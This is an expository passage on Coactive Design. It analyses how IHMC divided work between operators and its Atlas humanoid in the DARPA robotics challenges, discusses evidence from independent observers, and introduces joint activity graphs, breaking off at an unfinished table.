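After deriving the OPD requirements, the designer chooses a mechanism to meet each one. Johnson and colleagues note that a requirement can almost always be met in more than one way, and they expect the choice to remain more of an art than a science. A mechanism is more useful if it serves several relationships. For example, regular progress updates let a partner follow the work and learn when it is finished.

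The designer then has to check how each new mechanism affects the rest of the system. Johnson and colleagues illustrate both steps with IHMC's entry in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition that DARPA held in simulation in June 2013. They were on the team and based the whole system on Coactive Design.

### The rules of the competition

Each team operated a simulated version of Atlas, a humanoid robot with 28 powered joints, a stereo camera and a laser range finder. There were three tasks:

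- walk across mud, hills and debris
- pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve
- climb into a utility vehicle, drive it along a road with obstacles and get out.

Every team had five runs at each task and 30 minutes for each run, all within 56 hours. Each run was worth up to four points, so the maximum score was 60. The runs differed in the positions and colours of objects and in how stiffly the valve turned, and DARPA kept these details secret beforehand. DARPA ranked the teams by points, speed and how little data they used.

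The operators could see only what their own software showed them, over a connection that DARPA had deliberately degraded. A message and its reply took at least 500 milliseconds. According to DARPA (2013), the total data allowed in a run ranged from 60 to 900 megabits. Spread evenly over 30 minutes, 60 megabits is about 33 kilobits per second.

DARPA wanted these limits to push teams towards autonomy. According to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA VRC Challenge Results*, DARPA hoped that an operator would send a command such as "open door" and leave the robot to move its own joints. IHMC chose to build a human-machine team instead, and was willing to lose some credit for bandwidth to keep the operator involved.

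### Dividing up the work

Johnson and colleagues made an interdependence analysis table for one part of the hose task, picking up the hose. The team consisted of the robot and one operator. Four of the steps led to quite different decisions:

| Step | Who could do it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the footsteps | The robot, with little useful help from the operator | Leave it to the robot and make the walking software reliable |
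| Recognise the hose | The operator, easily | Leave it to the operator |
| Place the hand for grasping | Either, but neither with full reliability | Support both, and let each help the other |
| Check the grasp | The operator, but not the robot | Give the operator a suitable view |

The delay ruled out any help with balance. According to IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)* (2017), the team's final report, the control software sent commands to the joints 200 times a second. It would send 100 sets of commands in the half second a message and its reply took. Each time, the software chose the joint movements and the forces on the feet together, so that the robot never attempted a movement that needed more grip than it had.

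The operator still decided where the robot would walk, dragging a ring on the screen to set the destination, the direction the robot faced and the size of its steps. The software then displayed the planned footsteps and coloured each one by risk, which it judged from the slope of the ground and the distance from the previous step. If a step looked dangerous, the operator could move it or change the whole path. Only the robot could perform the balancing, but the operator contributed a great deal to walking as a whole.

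Recognising the hose was easy for a person, and Johnson and colleagues doubted that software would ever do it as reliably. Leaving out automatic recognition saved time, which mattered because the team had only nine months to prepare. They gave the same reason for not developing automatic obstacle avoidance for walking.

The team did not always save effort this way. It wrote two programs to drive the car autonomously, using a map of the road made from the robot's camera images, but ran out of time to integrate them. Quirks in the simulated physics caused further problems. In the competition, the operator steered with the keyboard arrow keys.

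The operator could give the robot a better estimate of the hose's position to help it place its hand. The software could also make the robot's arm easier for the operator to control.

### The mechanisms and the requirements they met

To check a grasp, the operator had to see the hand and the hose clearly, but the robot's hand hid the hose from the camera when it picked the hose up from a table. IHMC therefore built a three-dimensional model of the robot and its surroundings from the robot's sensor data. The left half of the operator's screen showed live video inside this model, from the robot's point of view. The right half showed a third-person view that the operator could turn to any angle.

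The operator changed the angle of the third-person view an average of 34 times per run over the five hose runs, and issued 87 per cent of the commands that went through the two views from this one. These figures show how heavily the operator relied on the third-person view, but not how many points it was worth. Johnson and colleagues say this view was the only way to verify the grasp.

The model also had to fit within the data limits. The software sent laser measurements only if they changed the model, so a wall added no further data once the model contained it. It also used more detail for objects near the robot than for distant ones. With these two methods, IHMC reduced the laser data to between 10 and 20 kilobits per second. Video at the lowest quality, one small picture per second, took another 10 kilobits per second. Together, the laser data and video would fit within an average of 33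 kilobits per second, which shows how sufficient observability can work in practice. The operator could also adjust the video to the task, since driving needed more pictures per second than walking.

The robot needed the position and orientation of the hose before it could walk up to it or reach for it. The operator supplied both with a movable virtual hose, one of several objects that Johnson and colleagues call "manipulables". The operator placed it on the video or in the model and dragged it until it matched the sensor data.

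The virtual hose also let the operator see and correct for errors in the robot's estimate of its own position. These errors made the virtual hose drift away from the hose in the sensor data, and the operator could drag it back into place. In the hose runs, the operator made 34 adjustments after the initial placement. Johnson and colleagues believe that ignoring the drift could easily have caused an error or even prevented them from completing the task.

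The same virtual object served as a reference for where the robot should stand and how it should plan its footsteps. Similar objects represented the spigot and the valve. The operator could click once to line up the nozzle with the hand or the hand with the spigot.

Reaching was difficult because Atlas's arms cannot reach every position that a person might expect, and it is hard to tell from a picture which positions are possible. IHMC used inverse kinematics, the calculation of the joint angles needed to put the hand in a chosen position, and displayed the result as a virtual arm before the robot moved. The arm was green if the robot could reach the position and red if it could not.

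The virtual arm met requirements under all three OPD properties. It made the arm's limits observable and let the operator predict whether a command would work. It made the robot easier to direct, because the operator could drag the virtual hand instead of controlling six joints separately. In Studeri's *IHMC's 'Running Man' is second best in robotics competition*, John Carff, the team's main operator in the later physical competition, says that some teams could only tell their robot to move somewhere. IHMC could preview the path and check that the arm would not hit anything.

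The operator used the virtual arms for 99 per cent of all arm commands in the hose runs. The remaining 1 per cent controlled individual joints, and Johnson and colleagues report that three of the five runs would have failed without this option. A designer who looked only at frequency of use might have removed joint-level control. This is the strongest evidence from the hose task for supporting more than one way to do a step. However, nobody repeated the runs without joint-level control, so the claim that three would have failed depends on the team's judgement.

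IHMC also displayed the region of the hand in which a grasp would work. A robot hand adapts less to an object's shape than a human hand does, so the object has to be in the right place. The operator could move the hand around this region as well as around the robot's joints, for example to rotate the hand around the hose and grasp it from another direction. The team used the same feature to grip the roll cage when the robot got into and out of the car.

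### What went wrong with scripting

To reduce the operator's work, the team tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose. It recorded the sequence of commands from a successful attempt as a script for the robot to play back, but playback often failed.

The robot had no way to check its own grasp. When the operator controlled each movement, they could check whether the hand was in the right place before continuing. The script took over the movements but gave the operator no chance to check, so a small error in placing the hand could spoil the rest of the sequence.

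In 2002, Christoffersen and Woods called the mistaken assumption behind such designs the substitution myth. In later slides, Johnson and colleagues quote their definition of it as the idea that technology can be introduced as "a simple substitution of machines for people". On this view, a machine can take over part of the work and improve a result such as speed or the number of errors without changing the rest of the system. In practice, the change may also affect what the remaining people need to know and do.

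In Coactive Design, this warning applies to every mechanism, including those that support teamwork. A new mechanism can change the OPD requirements of other relationships, or add or remove relationships. The designer therefore has to recheck the interdependence analysis table after each change, and may need to revise the assessments or choose another mechanism. The system goes on to conventional tests of performance and usability only when the result is acceptable.

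IHMC next let the operator play the script one step at a time. The screen showed each action before the robot carried it out, so the operator could predict the movement and check the grasp. But if something was wrong, the operator could only abandon the script and make a new one. The operator was likely to have to do this repeatedly, because the robot was rated yellow for placing its hand, meaning it could do it but not with full reliability.

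The final version therefore let the operator change a step, repeat it or skip it. As IHMC explains, each recorded command appeared on the screen as if the operator had just created it. A command to move the robot's pelvis, for example, appeared as a translucent pelvis in its intended position. The team also recorded movements relative to the object the robot was handling. If the hose was in a different place, the operator could move the virtual hose and the script would adjust.

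The robot used an average of ten scripts in each hose run, or 50 in total. Half of the scripts ran without intervention. In an average run, the operator paused nine times to check the robot's performance and made seven corrections. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed to achieve their purpose. The team recovered from all eight by trying again, making adjustments or using another approach.

If each script succeeds 84 per cent of the time and failures are independent, ten scripts in a row will all succeed only about 17 per cent of the time (0.84¹⁰). Most runs would therefore include at least one failure, so the ability to recover could matter a lot. The real failures may not have been independent, but the 84 per cent rate already includes the operator's corrections, so fully automatic playback might have done worse.

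The scripting problem also shows a limit of the analysis. The table contained the information needed to foresee the problem, but the team discovered it through what Johnson and colleagues call "many frustrating failures" and then used the table to understand what had gone wrong. A designer could use the table earlier by asking, for every step that a proposed script covers, who will check it and who can correct it.

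### What the result can show

IHMC won with 52 of the 60 possible points. The table gives the results of the top five teams and the ninth-place team. The bandwidth score is higher for teams that used less of their allowance.

| Team | Points | Falls | Bandwidth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHMC | 52 | 12 | 95 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) | 39 | 12 | 99 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | 34 | 20 | 77 |
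| TRACLabs | 30 | 19 | 98 |
| NASA JPL, UCSB and Caltech | 29 | 22 | 98 |
| Case Western | 23 | 29 | 81 |

DARPA reports that 26 teams qualified, while IHMC describes a field of 22. IHMC scored 20 points for walking, 19 for the hose task and 13 for driving, so it would have matched WPI's total even without the driving points. It also had the fourth-best bandwidth score of the top nine teams, so keeping the operator closely involved evidently did not require an unusual amount of data.

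Johnson and colleagues attribute the result partly to resilience, because they completed most of the work even though their robot fell 12 times. In one walking run, the robot fell on the hills, got up and earned full points. In another run, the car left the road and the jolt moved the robot out of position. The automatic method of selecting reverse gear then failed, but the operator could see the problem and engage reverse another way.

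In one hose run, the robot fell and ended up under the table, and it is unclear whether it recovered. IHMC reports in its list of results that the robot got up and finished, but the accompanying text describes it as stuck there until time ran out. The run earned three points out of four.

WPI's robot also fell 12 times, but WPI scored 13 points fewer than IHMC. This is consistent with IHMC recovering better from falls, although WPI may have lost points for other reasons.

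The competition had no control condition, such as a second IHMC team with the same software but without Coactive Design. Other advantages could explain part of the lead. The team already had strong walking software and tools for simulating it, and it trained its operators intensively. Anyone on the team could try out as an operator, but had to earn all four points reliably over many practice runs and requalify whenever the software changed. The team also built extra practice courses and let each operator specialise in one task.

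DARPA had funded IHMC's preparations, while WPI had to pay for its own. But funding alone does not explain the ranking, since six of the 11 funded teams finished outside the top nine.

Some of IHMC's mechanisms were not unique either. *A Summary of Team MIT's Approach to the Virtual Robotics Challenge* (Tedrake, Fallon and colleagues, 2014) describes a three-dimensional view of the robot and its surroundings. MIT's operators could preview a movement as a series of ghost images of the robot and change the plan before sending it. They could also help with perception and planning. MIT still scored 18 points fewer than IHMC, so these features were not enough to win.

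One difference between the teams was how they got the robot into the car. Tedrake and colleagues used a scripted jump that left the robot in positions from which it could not drive. IHMC used scripts that the operator could check and adjust, with movements recorded relative to the car. Editable scripts seem to have been useful there, but the teams also differed in their control software and in how they moved the robot into its seat.

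The result shows that close human involvement could succeed under limits meant to encourage autonomy, but it cannot show how many of the 52 points came from the interdependence analysis. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same mechanisms without Coactive Design, but they claim that the method is repeatable and gives designers reasonable criteria for judging their choices. To test that claim, other teams would have to use the method and compete with similar teams that did not.

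## Operating the real Atlas in the DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA followed the simulated round with two competitions for physical robots, the Trials in December 2013 and the Finals in June 2015. IHMC operated a real Atlas and came second in both. The robot had faults that had not appeared in simulation, including misleading sensor readings, weak knees and fragile hands. Independent researchers watched many of the teams attempt the same tasks, so these events provide better evidence of how much the operators mattered than the simulated round does.

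### The Trials

The Trials consisted of eight separate tasks with 30 minutes for each. A team could earn three points for partial progress on a task and a fourth for finishing without anyone intervening. IHMC went to Miami with a fairly exact idea of what it could do:

| Task | What the robot had to do | IHMC's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Drive past obstacles, get out and travel to an exit | Did not prepare |
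| Terrain | Cross ramps and cinder blocks | Four points |
| Ladder | Climb about 2.4 metres | Had never tried it |
| Debris | Remove ten pieces and go through the doorway | One point, because it was slow |
| Door | Pass through three doors | Four points |
| Wall | Cut a triangle out of plasterboard with a power tool | Four points |
| Valve | Close three valves | Four points |
| Hose | Attach a fire hose to a spigot | Two points |

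The operators could not see the robot directly. DARPA switched their connection between a good state, with one megabit per second and a delay of 100 milliseconds, and a bad state, with 100 kilobits per second and a delay of one second. Even the bad state allowed about three times the average data rate of the most restricted simulated runs, but its delay was at least twice the minimum delay in those runs.

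IHMC's interface depended on an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings, which was much harder to build from real sensors. When a laser beam hit both the edge of an object and the wall behind it, the sensor reported a distance between the two. A valve on the operator's screen therefore had false points trailing back to the wall, which made it hard to judge where to put the robot's hand behind the wheel. The team coloured the points by distance so that the operator could estimate the valve's real thickness.

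The manufacturer had calibrated the arm joints only crudely, so the arm on the screen was not exactly where the real one was. In simulation, the operator had relied on a virtual arm to predict whether a reach would work, but on the real robot the accuracy of that prediction depended on the calibration. The team fixed a target to the end of each arm, photographed it in many positions and calculated corrections, which reduced the total squared error in the images by a factor of 2,700. It also displayed the laser points that fell on the robot's own body, so the operator could compare an arm's position according to the joint readings with its position according to the laser.

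Other additions made up for the robot's physical limits. Atlas could nod but not turn its head, so IHMC projected video from the head and two wide-angle chest cameras onto a virtual dome, which let the operator look around without moving the robot. Coloured indicators showed when a joint was close to the end of its range. The hands broke so often that the team replaced them with simple hooks wherever a task allowed. Atlas opened the doors with two hooks and used two real hands only for the debris.

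The operator could give some commands at a higher level than in simulation. To get the robot through a door, the operator laid a virtual door over the camera image and clicked on it. The robot then used points attached to the virtual door to find its way. The robot's estimate of its position still drifted, so the operator occasionally had to realign the virtual door, as with the virtual hose.

IHMC's walking controller was not ready for the qualifying tests before the Trials, so the team connected its interface to the controller that Boston Dynamics supplied with the robot and qualified with that. The switch made use of the coactive system model's separation between teamwork and each party's internal workings. It took some effort, because some of the interface's functions did not match the behaviours that the Boston Dynamics controller offered.

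The Trials went largely as the team had predicted. The team scored nothing on the ladder but earned all four points for the hose, which it had attached only once in the laboratory. The main accident happened at the valves. Turning them required a deep squat that pushed the robot's knees to the limit of their strength, and the crew knew the right knee was prone to fail. They forgot to make the robot stand up before it walked, and the knee collapsed. A better display might not have prevented the fall, because the crew already had the information. They needed a reminder at the right moment, which they arranged for the Finals.

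IHMC also won awards for the best performance on two of the eight tasks. According to TRACLabs, which came sixth, 16 teams took part. *Seven Cardinal Virtues for Human-Machine Teamwork*, a 2014 article by the developers of Coactive Design, uses the competition to illustrate their wider argument about teamwork.

### The Finals

In the Finals, DARPA combined eight tasks into a single course with a one-hour time limit. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects* reports that 23 teams took part. The robots had to drive a vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, cross rubble, climb stairs and complete a surprise task. The surprise task was pulling a lever on the first day and moving a plug between sockets on the second. Each task was worth one point. A robot that fell and needed help lost ten minutes.

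A slow 9,600-baud link stayed open throughout the course. It could carry the robot's joint angles, but during degraded periods the operators received new camera images and laser scans only occasionally. Boston Engineering (2022), which led an independent study of both events, describes how IHMC turned the valve with very few new images. The operator placed a virtual valve in the last good scan, and the software then used only the joint angles to show the arm moving relative to the virtual valve.

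This technique works only if the robot can track its own position from its joints. Some teams made movements that were correct for an outdated scan and closed the robot's hand beside the valve. The technique would also be less useful where other things were moving.

The Trials allowed 30 minutes per task, but the Finals allowed an average of only seven and a half, which left the operator less time to do things by hand. IHMC therefore gave the software more to do. In the simulated round the operator had recognised the hose unaided, but for the Finals the team added computer vision to help locate objects and a microphone as another source of information. A checkerboard on the bonnet of the car let the robot work out its own position in the vehicle. The operator was still good at these jobs, but automating them had become more worthwhile because time and data were scarcer.

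The team also changed the equipment to get around physical limits that no interface or division of labour could have overcome. Atlas was too big for the driver's seat, so it drove from the passenger side with a handle clamped to the steering wheel and a hydraulic link to the accelerator. It could not step down to the ground in one movement, so the team added a step to the car.

### The crew and the two falls

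Four people operated the robot at the Finals, but only the primary operator, John Carff, sent it commands. Duncan Calvert, the co-pilot, read reminders from a checklist the team had compiled from mistakes in practice. Matthew Johnson and Jerry Pratt planned the order and strategy of the run, and Pratt kept in radio contact with the team members near the robot. IHMC says it collected data on the co-pilot's interventions and found that these interventions could prevent many failures, but its final report gives no figures.

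In the terms of the interdependence analysis table, the co-pilot is a supporting team member for the operator. Coactive Design usually concentrates on the relationship between a person and a machine, but here a second person, the co-pilot, provided observability of the operator's actions and could intervene before a mistake reached the robot.

IHMC's robot nevertheless fell twice on the first day. It first fell on the cinder blocks, as it stepped forward and down from a high block to a tilted one. Atlas's ankles could not bend far enough for such a step in its normal posture. The crew knew they could solve this by changing the walking settings so that the robot leaned differently and stood taller, but they did not realise that this step required the change, and the robot fell backwards. After a reset, it went back through the door and crossed the blocks safely with the adjusted settings.

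By then the crew was running out of time. The robot swayed and behaved erratically at the stairs, and it fell on the first step. IHMC attributes this to haste, a bug in the stair-climbing software and oscillations that it thinks resulted from the earlier fall. The run earned seven points.

The robot's ankle limit was fixed, so software could in principle have checked each planned step against it. IHMC's interface had already coloured footsteps by risk in the simulated round. On the cinder blocks, however, the operators seem to have decided to change the settings without the robot's help. Treating "choose the walking settings" as a separate step in the analysis would have shown that this important decision had no support from the robot.

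The falls also shifted the structure of the robot's chest, which upset the calibration, and the team decided to operate more slowly on the second day. The team fixed the bug, revised its method for the stairs and practised again. The robot then completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, winning second place and a $1 million prize. In the laboratory, the team had completed everything except driving in less than 40 minutes.

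Falls had mattered less in simulation, where IHMC's robot could get up again. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, draws on team reports and videos of the runs. It reports that no two-legged robot that fell at the Finals got back up. To recover from a problem, someone therefore had to notice it and stop before the robot fell.

### Refining the method from recorded data

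*Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials* (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2015) presents lessons about human-robot teamwork alongside others about reliable hardware, sound software practice and two-legged walking. *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2017) covers the whole competition and describes refinements to Coactive Design that helped the designers connect theories of human-machine interaction to both the implementation and the data. The team reports that this helped them spend limited resources on the problems most critical to success.

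During the Trials phase, the team built a logging system that recorded the robot's state and the controller's variables and played them back in time with video. After the stairs fall, the team used the log to find the software bug. Designers can also use such logs to correct the table. If they rate a robot green for climbing stairs and the logs show repeated failures, they have a reason to change the colour and look for a supporter. However, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, the competition schedule left little room for controlled experiments, so it was easier to tell from the data where the system failed than what the method had improved.

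### How other teams divided the work

Most of the successful teams divided the work between operator and robot in a similar way. Atkeson and colleagues were surprised at how much the approaches had in common, especially among the best Atlas teams. An operator typically indicated a target in an image or a laser scan. The robot planned its steps and kept its balance, and the operator could correct the plan. No robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous, even for a single task.

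The Robot Report notes that KAIST, the South Korean team that won, designed its software for low bandwidth. The team's main advantage may have been its robot's mechanical design, which let it walk on two legs or kneel and roll on wheels. Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue, which came third, also had a robot that could change its shape. When the robot fell in the doorway, it rearranged its limbs into a four-legged stance and got up without a reset. Only these two teams and IHMC finished all eight tasks within the hour.

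The Robot Report describes IHMC's approach as "a sliding scale of autonomy" in which the operator took over when the robot got stuck or expected problems. This description leaves out the operator's help when nothing had gone wrong, such as placing the virtual valve. Tony Stentz, Tartan Rescue's leader, said that the robot and the human each do the part that suits them best. That is close to the function allocation of the 1950s, but Stentz also thought the real advance was people and robots working together. Evidently, teams with different theories could arrive at similar ways of working.

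MIT's operators fitted virtual models of objects to the sensor data and used them to tell a motion planner what the robot should do. The planner then worked out how to move the whole body. MIT also developed an automatic reaction in which the robot quickly placed a foot to catch itself when it detected an imminent fall. The operator could not have helped with this, for the same reason that IHMC had left balance to the robot in simulation.

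WPI-CMU, a joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, also had an Atlas but chose to ignore speed. It finished its first run only about 30 seconds before the hour was up. ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports that it scored 14 of the 16 points available over the two days. IHMC scored 15. WPI-CMU was the only team to attempt every task without a fall or physical help. It lost its two points at the wall, once because of a mistake in the program's design and once because an arm failed.

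Part of WPI-CMU's reliability came from a warning system that estimated the forces between the robot and its surroundings. In practice, when the robot's head caught on a door frame as it stepped sideways, the software detected an unexpected sideways force and kept both feet on the ground. During the drill task, the robot began to push itself over, and the software froze it so that the operator could move it back to a safe posture. Knee cameras also let the operators check whether each foot had landed where planned.

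This is a good example of opportunistic interdependence, although WPI-CMU did not present it in those terms. The robot detected trouble faster than a person could, and the person was better at deciding how to recover. Stopping gave the person time to help. IHMC also provided warnings of various dangers, but the warnings did not prevent either of its robot's falls.

TRACLabs wrote software for Atlas and kept the human operator involved as much as possible, but this did not make up for weaknesses in what the robot could do. The team came sixth in the Trials, and at the Finals it had trouble with the behaviours supplied by Boston Dynamics.

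### Mistakes by the operators

All top six teams at the Finals reported major operator errors that caused a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Haste affected the operators, but Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that robots fell because they moved too fast. The researchers concluded that operators were responsible for much of the robots' good performance and many of their failures, and that better human-robot interaction would be the most cost-effective way to improve results.

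They proposed simplifying the interface by minimising the information it displays and the options the operator must choose from. They suggested that the ideal might be a large green button to go and a much larger red one to stop. But they also found that operators across the teams wanted to control their robots at many levels, from single joints to whole tasks, and to switch between levels quickly.

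It is hard to satisfy both demands. In the simulated hose task, IHMC had rarely used joint-level control but credited it with saving several runs. One possible compromise is a plain default screen with the other controls easy to reach. The checklist and co-pilot are another, because they help people use a complicated interface without removing options.

### What independent observers found

DARPA chose Boston Engineering to lead a group of researchers who studied both events. They watched the robots on the course and, if a team agreed, the operators in the control room. They divided each task into subtasks and recorded attempts, times, falls and other incidents, rather than relying on the final score. They then compared these results with each team's interface and with how much the operators had to do.

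At the Trials, the observers saw operators spend much of their effort establishing a shared understanding of the scene with the robot, for example by placing a virtual object where the robot could use it. This resembles the common ground that Coactive Design is meant to support. Operators knew the exact dimensions of the equipment beforehand, but in a real disaster they would have to identify an object before they could place a model of it.

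Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, report that a combination of features helped performance, including a balance between what the operator and the robot could each do. Combining several kinds of sensor data in one picture that the operator could view from different angles also helped. IHMC's interface had both features, though 19 of the 20 teams in the study combined their sensor data in this way.

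In simulation before execution, the operator sees a movement on the screen before the robot makes it. This was the only interface technique for which Boston Engineering found a statistically significant difference between teams that used it and teams that did not. Among highly trained teams, those that used it were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks.

Such a preview is one of IHMC's main mechanisms for predictability, so the result gives the method some support from outside the group that developed it. However, the comparison was observational, and teams able to build a good preview may also have been better at other things. Among teams whose interaction techniques the researchers rated highly, those with a preview completed more tasks but also had more incidents, perhaps because they attempted harder work.

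The study also found little correlation between a team's autonomy and its performance, even though DARPA had designed the event to favour autonomy. Some successful teams changed how they involved the operator to suit the data limits, while others ignored the limits. These findings support IHMC's decision not to pursue autonomy for its own sake, but they are not evidence that less autonomy would have been better.

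The researchers also predicted each team's score, based on interface design, strategy, training and the lessons of the Trials. Their predictions were within one point for 71 per cent of teams, compared with 45 per cent for the teams' own predictions and 31 per cent for random guesses. Interaction and training therefore seem to have helped predict the scores, though a one-point margin is generous on a scale of zero to eight.

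### How much to credit to the design method

The shape of the robot had a large effect on performance. Four of the top five robots at the Finals, all except IHMC's, were statically stable, meaning they could hold a posture without actively balancing, usually on wheels or tracks. Stable robots fell in 2.4 per cent of their attempts at moving around, compared with 10.3 per cent for the others. The stable robots eventually completed every subtask at the door, while the others completed about 80 per cent. Two of the seven stable robots still scored no points.

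Comparing KAIST and IHMC on the second day shows where the base helped. Each figure is a team's time as a percentage of the average time for all teams that completed the same work, so lower is faster.

| Work | KAIST | IHMC |
|---|---|---|
| Travel to the door | 57.5 | 28.8 |
| Open the door | 23.1 | 46.2 |
| Go through the doorway | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Pick up the drill and switch it on | 113.9 | 81.3 |
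| Carry the drill to the wall | 54.9 | 27.5 |
| Cut the hole | 58.7 | 78.3 |

KAIST was twice as fast as IHMC at opening the door and going through it. Its robot was kneeling, so its operators had less reason to worry about losing balance or hitting the frame, though the robot had needed time to change posture on the way there. IHMC saved time at the wall by positioning its robot where it could pick up the drill and begin cutting with very little walking. That advantage came from planning, which the crew had practised several times a day in the final weeks.

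Seven teams used an Atlas at the Finals, with the same sensors in its head, and only IHMC completed all eight tasks. Comparing these teams removes most of the difference in hardware, but they did not all use the same walking software. IHMC had worked on walking for years and wrote its own controller. According to Studeri, DARPA thought IHMC's software so robust after the Trials that it asked for other teams to be allowed to use it. The account does not separate the effect of the controller from that of the interface.

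IHMC also attributes its success to more than its design method. In its final report, it says a major reason was that one software tool could fail and restart without bringing the robot down, and it stresses strict operator training and the logging system. Designing for failure in this way fits well with Coactive Design, but good engineers do it without an interdependence table.

Chance also played some part. With the same crew, robot and method, IHMC scored seven points one day and eight the next, and one badly chosen step accounted for much of the difference. If only the first day had counted, IHMC would have had as many points as WPI-CMU. The ranking also depends on what earns points. Atkeson and colleagues argue that a robot is useless in a disaster if people have to rescue it. By that standard, WPI-CMU and Tartan Rescue did better than IHMC, because neither needed physical help to continue.

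IHMC placed first in simulation and then second in two hardware competitions, so its success is unlikely to have been mere luck. The independent findings suggest that previews and well-trained operators helped. They do not show how much interdependence analysis contributed, because other teams arrived at many of the same mechanisms without it, and IHMC had unusually strong walking control.

### IHMC's humanoids after the Finals

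In a further year of research, IHMC gave Atlas more autonomy while still letting the operator intervene. Developers combined simple behaviours, such as walking to a place or grasping, into longer ones. In one demonstration, Atlas found balls on the floor and picked them up by itself. Each behaviour reported its state and planned actions to the operator. If the operator saw a badly placed footstep, they could pause the robot, correct the step and let the behaviour resume from the same point. The operator could also tell the robot where an object was instead of waiting for the robot to search for it.

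The team also taught Atlas to walk on surfaces that supported only part of the foot, such as the edges of tilted cinder blocks. After each step, the robot shifted its weight to find which part of the foothold was solid. These results came from a laboratory with good lighting and no communication failures. IHMC accepted that robots were not yet ready for disaster work. It hoped to eventually complete the competition tasks without an operator, which shows that it did not regard Coactive Design as an argument against autonomy.

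NASA used a version of IHMC's walking controller on its Valkyrie humanoid to help teams in the agency's Space Robotics Challenge. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) and the 2026 thesis on fast and adaptable humanoid behaviours continued to apply the design method to humanoids.

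## Carrying the analysis into running software

An interdependence analysis table shows the ways a team could divide a task, but during the work somebody has to choose one and notice when it stops being workable. In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, IHMC's crew did this by watching the same robot from one room. Members of a larger or more scattered team may not know what the others are doing. If a robot breaks down halfway through a job, a teammate needs to know that the job is unfinished, whether it can take over, and what the robot had already learned. A table completed months earlier can't provide this information.

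In their slides, Johnson and colleagues propose joint activity graphs (JAGs) to carry the analysis into a working system. Vignati, Johnson and colleagues formally define JAGs in *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022). They argue that engineers still build teams with tools made for the behaviour of single machines, and so have to use workarounds to handle coordination. A JAG describes work as joint from the start and treats work by a single performer as the simplest case.

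### The five parts of a graph

A JAG breaks an activity into smaller ones, much as the left side of the table does, but in a form that software can execute. Vignati and colleagues define each activity *d* by five elements:

d = ⟨J, s, I, O, B⟩

- J is the set of child activities that make up *d*, each defined in the same way. An activity with no children is a leaf.
- I is the set of inputs, meaning the information that *d* needs.
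- O is the set of outputs, meaning the results that *d* produces.
- s is the synthesis function, which works out the outputs of *d* from its own inputs and its children's outputs.
- B is the set of bindings, which show where data goes within *d*.

In symbols, the synthesis function and each binding *b* have this form:

s: (children's outputs ∪ I) → O

b ∈ (children's outputs ∪ I) × (children's inputs ∪ O)

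A binding therefore pairs a source with a destination. For example, it can pass one child's output to another child as input.

The synthesis function combines the results of a task's subtasks, a step that many task breakdowns leave out. Vignati and colleagues give the example of going to lunch, which consists of eating and paying. If the function is "and", both must succeed, but if it is "or", eating without paying counts as success. The function can also be an average, a minimum or any other calculation. In a leaf, the function calls either a machine's software or a screen where a person responds.

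Activities can run in parallel unless something prevents it, such as a binding that makes one activity wait for another's output. The definition has no separate element for order, so if a robot must wait for somebody to open a door, the designer could give the opening activity an output called "open" and bind it to the robot's next activity.

The definition also doesn't mark a binding as required or optional. The synthesis function partly conveys this distinction, because "and" makes every child necessary while "or" makes them alternatives. Keith Decker's earlier framework, TÆMS, was more explicit, since it let one task enable another or merely facilitate it, with a measurable effect on the other task's quality and duration. Vignati and colleagues believe that JAGs cover or generalise most, if not all, of TÆMS. However, the five elements have no obvious place to record the size of a facilitating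 effect, such as the two minutes a colleague's help would save.

### Assigning the work and sharing information

By design, a JAG does not specify who performs each activity, so different teams can use the same graph. A second program, the JAG Engine, reads the graph and tracks who is taking part in each activity. Each person or machine can have its own engine, or several can share one.

In IHMC's main demonstration, a game of capture the flag, every team member could by default take part in every activity. The software then ruled out members that lacked the necessary ability or resource. Only the drone carrying an object could drop it, but any teammate could suggest a route for the delivery. In the IA table, that teammate is a supporting team member. If the designer had made the whole delivery a single leaf, teammates could not have helped with the route.

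A separate strategy determines who does the work when several members are eligible. IHMC used simple rules based on distance and who came first. *A Unified Architecture for Dynamic Role Allocation and Collaborative Task Planning* (2023) describes more elaborate methods, including some that search for the assignment with the shortest total time. These searches can be slow for large problems, but methods that weigh each member's availability, ability and workload can be fast enough to reassign roles during the work. An engineer could use either kind with a JAG. The engine would show a human team member a proposed action, which the person could accept, reject or answer with another proposal.

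If several members work on the same activity, the software also has to combine their results. Vignati and colleagues classify the ways of doing this with categories from the psychologist Ivan Steiner. When people shovel snow, their work adds up, and when they guess a weight, their guesses can be averaged. A group can solve a maths problem if one member finds the correct answer. Climbing a mountain together requires everyone to reach the top, so the software can abandon this kind of activity as soon as one member becomes unable to take part.

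The engine uses the bindings to determine who needs new information. Information is relevant to a current activity if it matches one of the activity's inputs, or an input to any earlier activity whose results it relies on. For example, a newly discovered obstacle is relevant to a robot following a route because the route planner used the list of obstacles, even though the robot doesn't use the list directly. Teammates working on an unrelated part of the graph probably don't need this information.

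This gives software a rule for deciding what to share, but the rule covers only what the designer has made an input. If the destination is fixed in the program, news of a better one can't change where the robot goes. Vignati and colleagues say that inputs satisfy the requirements for observability, predictability and directability. Inputs give a teammate something to inspect and change, but the definition does not ensure that a person sees a value in time or understands it. The designer still has to derive those requirements from the analysis.

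### A graph for the soda robot

Suppose the soda robot is waiting at the open refrigerator and its owner is at her desk with the tablet. An invented graph for the rest of the job has one parent activity, "deliver the drink", and three children:

| Activity | Inputs | Output | Who can do it |
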